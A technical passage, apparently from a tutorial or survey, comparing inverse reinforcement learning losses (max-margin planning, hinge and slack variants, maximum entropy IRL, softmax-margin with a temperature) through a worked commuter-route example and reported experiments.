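Then v is at least as large as the optimal value of the augmented problem in every state. The optimal value function itself also satisfies these inequalities, so the smallest possible average of v over start states equals the maximum. The constraint becomes

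θ·Φ_E ≥ Σ_s P(start in s) v(s) for some such v,

and the solver can search for v and θ together. For the commuter with θ = (−1, −1) and c = 1, the junction is worth max(−4 + 1, −3) = −3 and home is worth max(−6 + 1, −2 − 3) = −5. The demonstrated route also scores −5, so the constraint holds exactly.

The result is a quadratic program that minimises a squared length subject to linear constraints, one per state-action pair and one per demonstration. It also works when transitions are random, since v averages over next states. It is slow on large maps because solving it is at least as hard as solving the MDP by linear programming, which is usually much slower than using a specialised planner.

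### Slack variables and the structured hinge loss

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and the features never cover everything that they care about, so there may be no θ that satisfies all the constraints. The soft-margin version gives each demonstration i a slack variable ζ_i, the amount by which it may fall short:

minimise (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q
subject to θ·Φ_i + ζ_i ≥ max_π [θ·Φ_π + cℓ_i,π] for every i.

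Here n is the number of demonstrations, Φ_i contains the features of demonstration i, ℓ_i,π measures how much π differs from that demonstration, β_i is a positive weight, and q is 1 or 2.

For fixed θ, the constraint sets a lowest permissible value for ζ_i. The objective grows with ζ_i, so a solution never uses more slack than it needs, and at the optimum

ζ_i = max_π [θ·Φ_π + cℓ_i,π] − θ·Φ_i.

This is the structured hinge loss. Substituting it into the objective removes the slack variables and the constraints, and with q = 1 and β = 1 it gives the max-margin dissimilarity in Neu and Szepesvári's framework. With weights (−1, −0.6), the park road scores −4.6 and the bridge −4.8. The perceptron loss is zero because the park road, the correct route, scores higher. The bridge's bonus of 1 raises its score to −3.8, so the hinge loss is 0.8, which is the required lead of 1 minus the actual lead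 of 0.2.

The hinge loss cannot be negative if the demonstration is one of the plans in the maximum, because its bonus is zero. Recorded data can break this condition, for example when a driver uses a road that is missing from the map. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, suggest replacing negative values with zero, which in effect ignores the recordings that produce them.

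The hinge loss also gives an upper bound on the loss of the learned plan π̂, the plan that scores highest without any bonus. Since π̂ scores at least as well as the demonstration, its bonus puts it ahead by at least cℓ_π̂, so the hinge loss is at least cℓ_π̂. Reducing the hinge loss therefore limits how much the learned plan can differ from the demonstration. The hinge loss is convex in θ because it is a maximum of linear functions, whereas ℓ_π̂ jumps as θ changes and is not convex.

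Suppose c is positive. With linear slack (q = 1), substituting θ = cθ′ turns the objective into c times the same objective with margin scale 1 and penalty λc. Only the direction of the weights affects which route is best, and that direction depends on c and λ only through their product, so a grid search over both settings is partly redundant. With squared slack (q = 2), c factors out and changes only the length of θ, so there is no need to search over c.

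The choice of q determines how the method distributes errors across demonstrations. Linear slack penalizes one demonstration that falls short by 2 the same as two that fall short by 1 each, while squared slack penalizes the single failure twice as much as the other two combined. The two also differ on clean data. In the commuter's problem, linear slack gives a = b = 1 and no violation whenever λ is at most ½. Squared slack gives a = b = 1/(1 + λ), which leaves a small violation for every positive λ, because a tiny violation, once squared, adds almost nothing to the objective.

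The weights β_i compensate for differences in demonstration length. A path of a thousand steps can accumulate a much larger hinge loss than one of ten steps and would otherwise dominate the sum. Ratliff and colleagues used squared slack in their experiments and set β_i to one over the squared path length, so that each term is the square of the average violation per step.

### Rescaling the margin or the slack

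Max-margin planning uses margin rescaling, where worse plans must trail by more. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, proposed slack rescaling as an alternative. The required lead is 1 over every wrong plan, but falling short costs more when the plan is worse. The slack at the optimum is

ζ = max(0, max_π ℓ_π [1 − (θ·Φ_E − θ·Φ_π)]).

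One objection to margin rescaling is that clearly wrong plans can dominate training. Suppose the commuter could also drive through the next town, at a loss of 20, and that this detour trails the right route by 15, while the bridge, with a loss of 1, trails it by only 0.2. Under margin rescaling with c = 1, the detour violates its constraint by 5 and the bridge by 0.8, so the next update targets the detour, even though it was never a serious candidate. Under slack rescaling, the detour satisfies its constraint, and the update targets the bridge instead.

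Another objection is that margin rescaling is not invariant to the units of the loss. This seems less serious, because if the loss doubles, doubling the slack penalty coefficient as well doubles the weight vector and leaves the predicted plans unchanged. Slack rescaling also needs its coefficient adjusted when the loss is rescaled.

Slack rescaling often gives more accurate predictions than margin rescaling, but it is poorly suited to planning. It multiplies one sum over actions by another, and an ordinary planner cannot maximise the product because it is no longer a sum over actions. Margin rescaling only changes the reward of each action, so an ordinary planner still works. Route planning depends on a fast planner, so I expect margin rescaling to be the better choice there in most cases.

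### Training by repeated planning

Ratliff and colleagues minimise the hinge loss with a subgradient method similar to the one used for the perceptron loss. Each round of training performs the following steps for each demonstration.

1. Add cℓ(s,a) to the reward of every action.
2. Run the planner on the augmented rewards and add up the features of the winning plan, Φ_θ,c.
3. Update the weights to θ + α[Φ_E − Φ_θ,c − λθ].
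4. If the planner needs it, move θ to the nearest weights that give every action a negative reward.

With squared slack, the feature difference in step 3 is also multiplied by twice the current hinge loss, so larger violations cause larger steps. Step 4 is needed for planners that require positive costs, such as A*, a standard shortest-path search. If the bonus exceeds the cost of a road, the augmented planner can keep lowering its total cost by driving round the block, unless the implementation forbids repeated visits.

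Suppose the weights start at (−1, −0.6), with α = 0.1 and no penalty. The bridge is the strongest competitor to the commuter's route, so the update adds 0.1 × (1, −2). This gives (−0.9, −0.8) and lowers the hinge loss from 0.8 to 0.3. The bridge is still the strongest competitor, so the next update gives (−0.8, −1), but the loss rises to 0.4 because the motorway's score is now too close to that of the commuter's route. The third update gives (−1, −0.9) and a loss of 0.2.

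Such increases are normal for this method. With a constant step size and a positive λ, the weights approach the solution quickly but then keep moving within a region around it. They converge to the solution if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but more slowly.

The method also works online, learning from one map and one corrected path at a time. If some θ* achieves the full margin on every map, the total loss of the planned paths over n maps grows no faster than order ‖θ*‖√(n ln n), so the average loss per map goes to zero. The bound does not depend on the size of the maps. Ratliff and colleagues point out that this relies on the margin growing with the loss, and that a loss of 1 for every imperfect path would give a much weaker bound.

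Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on overhead images and laser scans of outdoor terrain. On the same map, one example path taught the planner to follow roads and another taught it to hide among trees, and both behaviors carried over to a separate region. A classifier trained to predict the next step was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, since small errors add up over a long route. Most of this evidence consists of pictures of individual paths, so it is stronger evidence that the method can work than of how often it does. The planner also did somewhat better with a smoothed loss that treats nearby paths as nearly correct.

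### Two meanings of "soft"

A soft-margin method allows the demonstration to fall short of its required margin and measures the shortfall with slack. Softening the maximum means replacing it with a log-sum-exp, so that every plan influences the result and better plans influence it more. The two are easy to confuse, but a method can use either without the other.

Max-margin planning allows slack but still takes an ordinary maximum over competing routes. At weights (−1, −0.6), the slack is 0.8 and the update depends only on the bridge. The motorway has no influence until it becomes the strongest competitor.

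Maximum entropy IRL without a penalty on the weights has a softened maximum and no slack. If the commuter takes the park road on half of all days and each of the other two routes on a quarter, the average features are (4.25, 1.25). At temperature 1, the weights (−0.69, −0.69) produce these probabilities for the three routes. The model gives every route some probability and matches the demonstrated average features with no error.

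Maximum entropy IRL requires the model's feature expectations to equal the demonstrated ones exactly. It replaces the maximum over routes with a log-sum-exp, which the demonstration's score can never exceed because the log-sum-exp includes that score and adds something for every other route. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² softens the constraint as well, since the fitted features may then differ from the demonstrated ones by λθ. The original max-margin quadratic program, which has no slack variables, softens neither the maximum nor the constraints.

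### A bonus for leaving or a charge for staying

Ratliff and colleagues write the loss as a bonus for actions that the demonstrator avoided, while Neu and Szepesvári write it as a penalty on actions that the demonstrator took, equal to c times the demonstrator's visitation frequency. Both lower the demonstration's score relative to the alternatives, but they are not always equivalent.

Suppose there is one demonstrated path with no repeated actions, and a competing trajectory shares m of its T actions with that path. The Hamming loss gives the trajectory a bonus of c(T − m), while Neu and Szepesvári's version gives it a penalty of cm, or a bonus of −cm. The two bonuses differ by cT. If all trajectories have the same length, this difference is constant, so both versions select the same trajectory and make the same update. The only change is that a perfect fit has a loss of −cT in Neu and Szepesvári's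 version instead of zero.

The commuter's routes differ in length, with one action for the motorway and two for each of the others. Neu and Szepesvári's version assigns 0 to the motorway, c to the bridge and 2c to the park road, so the park road must now score at least 2c above the motorway and c above the bridge. With c = 1, the shortest weight vector is (−1.67, −1.33), compared with (−1, −1) under the Hamming loss. Splitting the motorway into two three-kilometre actions would make the two versions agree again by changing the Hamming answer, which shows how much the Hamming loss depends on how the map divides the roads.

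Parsing should meet the equal-length requirement. Neu and Szepesvári use grammars in Chomsky normal form, where every rule produces either two phrases or one word, so every tree for a sentence of K words uses 2K − 1 rules. However, each time a tree uses a rule, their parser applies a penalty of c times the number of times the correct tree uses that rule. If the correct tree uses rule A twice and rule B once, its total penalty is (2×2 + 1×1)c = 5c. A wrong tree that uses A three times has a penalty of 6c. The correct tree can then score up to c lower than this wrong tree and still count as the winner, so the penalty no longer guarantees a margin, and the upper bound on the loss no longer holds.

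### LEARCH and nonlinear costs

A linear reward is limited by its features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extended max-margin planning by adding new features during training, each learned by a simple classifier or regression. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell) describes the later LEARCH family ("learning to search"), which learns a cost function directly instead of using a fixed list of features.

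LEARCH keeps loss-augmented planning but changes the update. After each round of planning, it labels the feature vectors along the planned path +1, because their cost should rise, and those along the demonstrated path −1. It then fits a regression to these labels, adds a multiple of the fitted function to the logarithm of the cost function, and exponentiates to get the new cost. If the planner chooses the bridge over the demonstrated park road, the bridge's features (2, 2) get +1 and the park road's (3, 0) get −1. The side street is on both paths, so its two labels cancel.

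Working with the logarithm of the costs keeps them positive, as A* requires, and corresponds to the multiplicative updates in MWAL. It also suits terrain where some costs are hundreds of times larger than others. Early stopping takes the place of an explicit complexity penalty. *Learning to Search* proves that the exact update points in a direction that agrees with the negative gradient, but the proof does not cover the error that the regression introduces. The practical evidence is stronger, and includes hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain, as well as legged walking and grasping.

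### The same loss in inverse optimisation

Operations researchers arrived at the same loss through inverse optimisation, where the data are decisions, such as delivery routes or purchases, and the task is to find an objective that makes them optimal. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes classical methods, which require an exact fit, from data-driven methods, which minimise a loss. The classical methods for linear programs use the same duality argument that turns max-margin planning into a quadratic program.

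The suboptimality loss, a common choice, is the perceptron loss under another name, and it too is zero when the objective is zero. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) notes that the problem degenerates if the objective can be zero, and *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) avoids this by fixing the length of the fitted parameter vector. Adding slack variables is not enough by itself. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) gives each decision its own slack variable but requires no margin, so its loss is still zero at a zero objective.

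Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues add a distance between decisions to the suboptimality loss and call the result the augmented suboptimality loss. They point out that it reduces to max-margin planning when the distance is the Hamming distance and the features are linear. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) reuses this loss but multiplies the distance by an adjustable constant, which has the same role as c.

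Their derivation gives the margin a geometric meaning. They choose the "incenter" of the cone formed by the weights that explain the data. This is the direction farthest in angle from the cone's boundary, and it tolerates the largest disturbance to the data. They find it by minimising the length of θ while requiring a lead equal to the distance between the two plans' features. The commuter's cone runs from b = a/2 to b = 2a, and its incenter is a = b. The Hamming loss gave the same answer, but only because the motorway and the bridge are equally far from the park road in feature space.

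Training does not need a perfect planner. If each planning step comes within ε of the best augmented score, the error in the final loss bound grows by at most the average ε. This matters for problems such as delivery routing, where finding the exact optimum at every step would take too long.

An alternative to using a margin is to choose the reward closest to a prior guess. Junca and Leiva (2025) do this in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, where they write IRL with the same value-function inequalities but without the bonus. Ratliff and colleagues similarly suggested in 2006 penalising the distance from a prior guess instead of from zero. If the guess is any good, it seems a better source of information about the demonstrator than a count of differing road segments.

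Other recent work treats the margin as a property of the demonstrator's problem. In *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) assume a gap between the values of the best and second-best decisions. The learner's total loss then stays below a constant however many decisions it sees, whereas the standard bound grows with the square root of their number. However, the constant may be very large, because the minimum gap that *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) derives for general integer programs shrinks exponentially with the dimension of the problem.

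## One loss with a temperature and a margin

Max-margin planning gives a bonus to routes that leave the demonstrated one. Maximum entropy IRL omits the bonus and, unlike max-margin planning, lets every route affect the update. These choices are independent, so a method could also have both features or neither. A single loss covers all four combinations with two adjustable numbers, the margin scale c and a temperature η.

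### The maximum entropy distribution

Ziebart and colleagues start from the demonstrator's average features, Φ_E, and look for a probability distribution P over trajectories with the same averages. There are usually many. They pick the one with the highest entropy,

H(P) = −Σ_ξ P(ξ) log P(ξ),

which is zero when one trajectory has all the probability and largest when all trajectories are equally likely. Their reasoning is that any other choice would prefer some routes to others for reasons that the features don't contain. If the town has two identical park roads, for example, maximum entropy divides the trips evenly between them.

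In a deterministic environment, unlike a random one, the agent's actions fix the trajectory, so P can be any distribution over the legal trajectories. The problem is then a standard one for Lagrange multipliers. Give the feature constraint a multiplier θ, with one entry per feature, and give the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 a multiplier ν:

H(P) + θ·[Σ_ξ P(ξ)Φ(ξ) − Φ_E] + ν[Σ_ξ P(ξ) − 1].

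At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) is zero, which means that −log P(ξ) − 1 + θ·Φ(ξ) + ν = 0. Solving for P(ξ) gives

P_θ(ξ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ξ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)).

The multipliers are reward weights. A trajectory's probability depends only on its total reward θ·Φ(ξ), and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

To find θ, substitute P_θ back into the Lagrangian. The entropy is log Z(θ) minus the expected reward, the expected reward cancels, and what remains is

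log Z(θ) − θ·Φ_E,

to be minimised over θ. This is the maximum entropy dissimilarity in Neu and Szepesvári's framework. It is also the average of −log P_θ(ξ) over the demonstrations, so the search for the most spread-out distribution that matches the features and the search for the most likely weights under the exponential model are the same problem.

Requiring an exact match is too strict when the averages come from a small sample. Ziebart and colleagues point to a known result. If each average only has to match within a tolerance, the same derivation adds a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each weight, with larger penalties on the weights of less certain averages.

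### Adding up the routes

The sum Z(θ) has a term for every route, but the learner can compute it without listing them by working backwards from the destination, as in Bellman's equation, with a sum in place of the maximum. The destination has Z = 1. Each action's weight is the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the Z of the state it leads to, and each state's Z is the sum of its actions' weights. The probability of an action is its share of that sum. A second pass runs forwards from the start and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of times each action is taken, which gives the expected features.

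For the commuter with weights (−1, −1), the junction has Z = e⁻⁴ + e⁻³ ≈ 0.068, and home has Z = e⁻⁶ + e⁻² × 0.068 ≈ 0.0117. The commuter therefore takes the side street with probability 0.79 and, from the junction, the park road with probability 0.73. The whole park route has probability 0.79 × 0.73 ≈ 0.58, and the motorway and the bridge have probability 0.21 each.

On a real map, a driver can circle the block, so there are infinitely many routes and the sum may be infinite. Longer routes have lower rewards, but there are more of them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives a test for whether the loss is finite. The test uses a matrix whose entries are exp(reward) for each road between two places other than the destination. The loss is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1.

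If every junction has three onward roads, each with reward −k, the number of routes triples with each step while the weight of each route is multiplied by e⁻ᵏ. The sum of the weights converges whenever k is greater than ln 3, about 1.10. A reward of −1 per road works for a shortest-path planner, but in a large enough town it gives maximum entropy IRL an infinite loss. This makes training awkward, since an ordinary gradient step can move from a finite loss to an infinite one. The set of reward weights with finite loss is convex, so the loss stays finite along the straight line between any two settings in the set.

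### The four corners

To get the whole family, divide every score by a temperature η before exponentiating, multiply the logarithm by η to restore the units, and add the margin bonus cℓ(ξ, ξ_E) to each score:

J(θ) = η log Σ_ξ exp[(θ·Φ(ξ) + cℓ(ξ, ξ_E)) / η] − θ·Φ(ξ_E) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

With several demonstrations, the first two terms become averages over them. As the temperature η approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches an ordinary maximum. Combining the extreme values of the temperature and the margin gives four losses.

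| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | Maximum entropy | Softmax-margin |
| η → 0 | Perceptron | Max-margin planning |

The bottom right corner is max-margin planning with linear slack. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, named the top right corner, and traced the idea to two papers on speech recognition from 2006 and 2008. (CRF stands for conditional random field.)

One gradient serves all four. Write u(ξ) for the augmented score θ·Φ(ξ) + cℓ(ξ, ξ_E). Differentiating the first term of J produces a factor 1/η from inside the exponential, which cancels the η in front, and leaves a weighted average of the features:

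∇J(θ) = Σ_ξ P(ξ)Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ_E) + λθ, where P(ξ) ∝ exp(u(ξ)/η).

A gradient descent step therefore adds the demonstrated features to θ and subtracts the expected features under P. The bonus does not depend on θ, so it adds no separate term to the gradient. It affects the step only through P, where it makes routes that differ from the demonstration more probable than their rewards alone would. As η approaches zero, P concentrates on the route with the highest augmented score, and the step becomes the one that Ratliff and colleagues use for max-margin planning.

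This makes the softmax-margin loss easy to add to existing code. If the bonus is a sum over actions, the learner adds it to the rewards, as in max-margin planning, and runs the same backward and forward passes. However, the bonus makes the sum over paths more likely to diverge. In the town with three onward roads at every junction, the sum is certain to converge when k > c + η ln 3. At zero temperature the condition is k > c, the familiar requirement that a road's cost exceed its bonus.

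### Three routes

Suppose there are three routes. The demonstrated route, A, scores 2, while B scores 1.5 and C scores 0. B and C each have a loss of 1.

The perceptron loss is max(2, 1.5, 0) − 2 = 0, because A already has the highest score. The hinge loss adds a bonus of 1 to the scores of B and C, which gives max(2, 2.5, 1) − 2 = 0.5. The maximum entropy loss is log(e² + e^1.5 + e⁰) − 2 = 0.555, and the softmax-margin loss, with the same bonus as the hinge loss, is log(e² + e^2.5 + e¹) − 2 = 1.104. The last three columns below are the probabilities P in the gradient.

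| Loss | η | c | Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-margin planning | → 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |
| Softmax-margin | 1 | 1 | 1.104 | 0.331 | 0.547 | 0.122 |
| Softmax-margin, cooled | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5007 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 |

Any weight on A cancels against the demonstrated features, so only B and C affect the update. The perceptron makes no update. Max-margin planning moves the weights away from B's features and towards A's, and C has no effect. Maximum entropy moves them in the same direction about a third as strongly, and also slightly away from C's features. Softmax-margin moves them away from both B's and C's features more strongly than maximum entropy does. At a temperature of 0.1, its update is already hard to distinguish from that of max-margin planning.

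The soft losses also never reach zero. If B's score drops to 0.5, A leads every competitor by more than the required margin of 1, so the hinge loss is zero and only the penalty still affects learning. The softmax-margin loss is still 0.680, and training continues to reduce it by widening A's lead.

Gimpel and Smith use an identity to relate softmax-margin to the quantity most people care about, the expected loss of the model's own choices. At η = 1, the softmax-margin loss equals the maximum entropy loss plus log E[exp(cℓ)], where the expectation is over the maximum entropy distribution. In the example, that is 0.555 + 0.549 = 1.104. By Jensen's inequality, the second term is at least the expected value of cℓ, and here the expected loss is 0.426. The first term is never negative for a single demonstrated route, so softmax-margin is an upper bound on the expected loss. One can also minimise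 the expected loss directly, but that problem is not convex, and learning failed completely when Gimpel and Smith tried it from zero weights.

### How cold is cold enough

How close is the log-sum-exp to a true maximum? Let M be the highest augmented score among N routes. The sum of the exponentials includes exp(M/η), so it is at least that large. Each of its N terms is at most exp(M/η), so it is no larger than N exp(M/η). Taking logarithms and multiplying by η gives

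M ≤ η log Σ_ξ exp(u(ξ)/η) ≤ M + η log N.

For the three routes at η = 1, the softmax-margin loss is 1.104, which is between its bounds of 0.5 and 0.5 + log 3 = 1.599.

But N grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With b options at each of T steps, there are bᵀ routes, so the gap can be as large as ηT log b. To guarantee a gap of at most ε, the temperature η must be no higher than ε/(T log b), which shrinks as plans get longer. In a town with 30 successive two-way forks, log N is 20.8, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a temperature below 0.005.

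That guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the routes tie, and the actual gap can be much smaller. Suppose the wrong turn at each of the 30 forks costs 0.5. The sum then factorises over the forks, and the gap is exactly 30η log(1 + exp(−0.5/η)). At η = 1 the gap is 14.2, and the best route has a probability of less than one in a million, even though the right turn is the more likely one at every fork. At η = 0.1 the gap is only 0.02, about a hundredth of the worst-case bound of 2.08, and the best route has a probability of 82%. In practice, the gap is small when the temperature is small compared with the differences in score at each choice. If many choices are close to ties, the gap can approach the worst-case bound.

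Cooling also makes the loss harder to minimise. Without the penalty, its second derivative is the covariance of the features under P, divided by η. A covariance is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex at every temperature. But near a tie its curvature is ten times as large at η = 0.1 as at η = 1, so gradient steps have to be correspondingly shorter.

### Temperature without a margin

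It would be natural to suppose that maximum entropy IRL turns into max-margin planning as the temperature falls. It doesn't. To see why, substitute θ = ηθ′ and divide the loss by η:

J/η = log Σ_ξ exp[θ′·Φ(ξ) + (c/η)ℓ(ξ, ξ_E)] − θ′·Φ(ξ_E) + (λη/2)‖θ′‖².

This loss belongs to the same family, with temperature 1, margin scale c/η and penalty λη. Since θ and θ′ point in the same direction, they rank all routes identically.

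When c is zero, the temperature affects the learned probabilities only through the penalty. Without a penalty it has no effect on them, because the learner can rescale the reward to cancel any change in temperature. For example, the commuter who takes the park road on half of all days and each of the other two routes on a quarter has weights of (−0.69, −0.69) at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1 the weights are (−0.069, −0.069), and all three probabilities are the same.

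Lowering the temperature η to 0 with the weights held fixed turns the maximum entropy loss into the perceptron loss. In the three-route example, the loss falls from 0.555 at η = 1 to 0.0007 at η = 0.1, and approaches 0 in the limit. The hinge loss is 0.5 and comes entirely from the bonus, so lowering the temperature alone cannot produce it.

When c is positive, temperature does have its own effect, but that effect is tied to the margin. Multiplying the bonus by 5 at temperature 1 gives the same ranking as lowering the temperature to 0.2 with the original bonus and five times the penalty. Researchers who tune a multiplier on the bonus are therefore in effect tuning the temperature.

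Two papers on structured prediction vary the temperature but keep the task loss inside the exponential throughout. At temperature 1 their loss is therefore softmax-margin, and no temperature gives an ordinary conditional random field, which has no task-loss term. This is easy to miss because Hazan, Schwing and colleagues (2012), in *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction*, describe the temperature as leading from conditional random fields at 1 to structured support vector machines, the general form of max-margin planning, at 0. *Efficient Structured Prediction with Latent Variables for General Graphical Models* (2012) similarly calls the setting at temperature 1 maximum likelihood.

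### A margin without a bonus

The weights of maximum entropy IRL can still acquire a margin in another way. With a fixed penalty, lowering the temperature drives the weights to zero, because the penalised perceptron loss has its minimum there. By the substitution above, however, their direction is the same as the learner would find by staying at temperature 1 and reducing the penalty to λη.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie showed in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, for classifiers, this direction converges to the one with the largest minimum lead, for weights of a given length, as the penalty vanishes. The result requires separable data, meaning that some weights put the correct answer strictly ahead of every competitor on every example. With little penalty, the weights grow to make the log loss small. Once they are large, a competitor that trails by m adds about e⁻ᵐ to the loss. The closest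 competitor therefore adds far more than the rest, and the learner reduces the loss most by increasing the correct answer's lead over it.

The theorem requires a loss that falls fast enough for this to happen, as the log loss and the hinge loss do but a loss of 1/m does not. Rosset and colleagues prove the theorem for two classes and extend it to several classes with a separate weight vector for each. The same argument works for any finite set of routes with shared weights.

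The commuter always takes the park road, but the town now has a second bridge identical to the first. Max-margin planning ignores the duplicate and still treats a traffic light as equivalent to one kilometre. Maximum entropy counts both bridges as competitors, so it places more emphasis on making the park road score better than them. With λ = 0.1, a light is as bad as 1.14 kilometres. With λ = 0.000001, it is as bad as 1.02 kilometres, and the weights have grown from less than 2 to nearly 12. The duplicate's effect disappears as λ approaches zero, but very slowly. It disappears even more slowly for long plans, because the closest competitor has to outweigh exponentially many others.

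The resulting margin also differs from the one in max-margin planning, because every competitor has to trail the demonstration by the same amount, however similar the two are. When the loss counted kilometres driven off the demonstrated route, max-margin planning valued a light at 0.71 kilometres. Maximum entropy with a vanishing penalty values it at 1 kilometre whatever the loss function is, because the calculation doesn't use the loss function.

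Separable data are rare in IRL. If a commuter uses all three routes, no weights can rank every recorded trip strictly above the alternatives, so there is no positive margin and the maximum entropy weights settle at finite values. Rosset and colleagues consider separability a mild assumption when there are very many features, as in some modern reward models. They leave open whether maximizing the margin is a good goal, and note that statistical intuition favours keeping some penalty.

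### Entropy and margin as tie-breakers

Another way to compare the four corners is to ask which distribution over routes each one prefers. The log-sum-exp is itself the answer to a maximisation problem:

η log Σ_ξ exp(u(ξ)/η) = max_P [Σ_ξ P(ξ)u(ξ) + ηH(P)].

Substitute this into J and exchange the minimum over θ with the maximum over P. For a fixed P, the best weights are θ = (Φ_E − Σ_ξ P(ξ)Φ(ξ))/λ, which leaves

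min_θ J = max_P [ηH(P) + c Σ_ξ P(ξ)ℓ(ξ, ξ_E) − (1/2λ)‖Σ_ξ P(ξ)Φ(ξ) − Φ_E‖²].

*Approximated Structured Prediction for Learning Large Scale Graphical Models* (Hazan, 2010) derives a more general version of this. The last term penalises the distance between the distribution's features and the demonstrated features, more heavily as λ gets smaller. Among distributions that match equally well, the temperature favours those that spread their probability widely, and the margin favours those that differ most from the demonstration. If the temperature and margin are both zero, the only term left is the feature distance, which Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm minimises.

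Suppose the commuter always takes the first of the two identical park roads, and the second has a loss of 1. As the penalty vanishes, maximum entropy gives each road a probability of one half, max-margin planning puts all the probability on the second, and softmax-margin puts 0.27 on the first and 0.73 on the second. The perceptron allows any split. Their training losses cannot fall below 0.693, 1, 1.313 and 0 respectively, because no reward based on these features can tell the two roads apart. A large hinge loss can therefore come from near-duplicates of the demonstrated route in the map rather than from wrong weights.

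### Recordings with gaps

The family extends to partly observed demonstrations, such as a GPS recording that drops out between two junctions, so that several routes fit it. *Efficient Structured Prediction with Latent Variables for General Graphical Models* replaces the demonstrated route's score in the loss with a second log-sum-exp over all routes that fit the recording. The loss is then a difference of two convex functions, which need not be convex, so the learner can end up in a local minimum.

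The two kinds of uncertainty can also have different temperatures. *Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables* (2014) uses one temperature for the predicted output and another for the hidden part. Setting the first near zero and the second to 1 gives a margin method that averages over the possible ways to fill the gap. Setting both near zero gives one that uses only the single best guess, which seems risky if the gap is long.

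### What happened when people compared them

Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum entropy with max-margin planning on their Pittsburgh taxi data. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The most likely route under maximum entropy shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3% for max-margin planning and 72.4% for the fastest route. The maximum entropy route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 46.6% for max-margin planning.

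Maximum entropy has a temperature but no margin bonus, while max-margin planning has the bonus but no temperature, so the test cannot show which of the two caused the difference in results. Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the maximum entropy model to a fixed set of reasonably good routes, partly for speed and partly to limit cycles, which changed the alternatives against which the model compared each demonstrated route.

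The cleanest test covers all four corners, but on text rather than planning. Gimpel and Smith trained a model to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, using the same 1.3 million features for every loss. The scores below are F1 on the test set, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maximum | Perceptron, 83.98 | Max-margin, 85.28 |
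| Log-sum-exp | Log-likelihood, 85.46 | Softmax-margin, 85.84 |

Softmax-margin significantly outperformed the other three (p < 0.03). The bonus adds 1.30 points to the perceptron but only 0.38 to the log-likelihood, so the contributions of the two ingredients seem to overlap. The perceptron was also the only one of the four without a tuned penalty on the weights, which may explain some of its deficit. The ranking of the middle two is also unreliable, because max-margin was ahead of log-likelihood on the development data, by 91.17 to 90.79.

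Gimpel and Smith tried multiplying the bonus by 1, 5, 10 and 20, and 5 worked best for softmax-margin. In the family with c = 1, this is a temperature of 0.2, so the best setting lay between the corner and max-margin planning. Three other methods that use the task loss, including direct minimisation of the expected loss, scored between 85.59 and 85.72, too close to softmax-margin's score to tell them apart.

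Auli and Lopez, in *Training a Log-Linear Parser with Loss Functions via Softmax-Margin*, found larger gains in parsing. They trained on about 39,600 sentences and measured how many grammatical relations the parser recovered. Adding the bonus raised the labelled F-score from 87.73 to 88.09 with the usual aggressive pruning of the search, and from 87.65 to 88.58 with a wider search. The parser trained without the bonus did slightly worse with more parses to choose from, which suggests that it had not learned to reject some of the bad ones.

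The bonus in that experiment was an approximation. The F-score of a parse is a ratio rather than a sum over parts, so the usual passes cannot handle it. Auli and Lopez found an exact method that tracks how many relations each partial parse has recovered and how many of them are correct, but it increased training time by an order of magnitude. On a smaller version of the task, the exact method scored 87.71, against 87.69 for a simple count of wrong and missing relations. A similar approximation might be good enough in IRL when the desired loss is not a sum over actions.

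The bonus made less difference in speech recognition. In *A comparison of training approaches for discriminative segmental models*, Tang, Gimpel and Livescu compared the log loss, the hinge loss and two non-convex losses on recognising phonemes and on reading fingerspelled letters from video. The hinge loss did best, but only slightly better than the log loss, which uses no task loss. They did not test softmax-margin, but suggested it as future work because comparing it with the hinge loss would isolate the effect of smoothness. The hinge loss did depend on a good choice of ℓ. On both tasks, it did better when ℓ penalised spurious segments as well as missing ones than it did with the standard ℓ.

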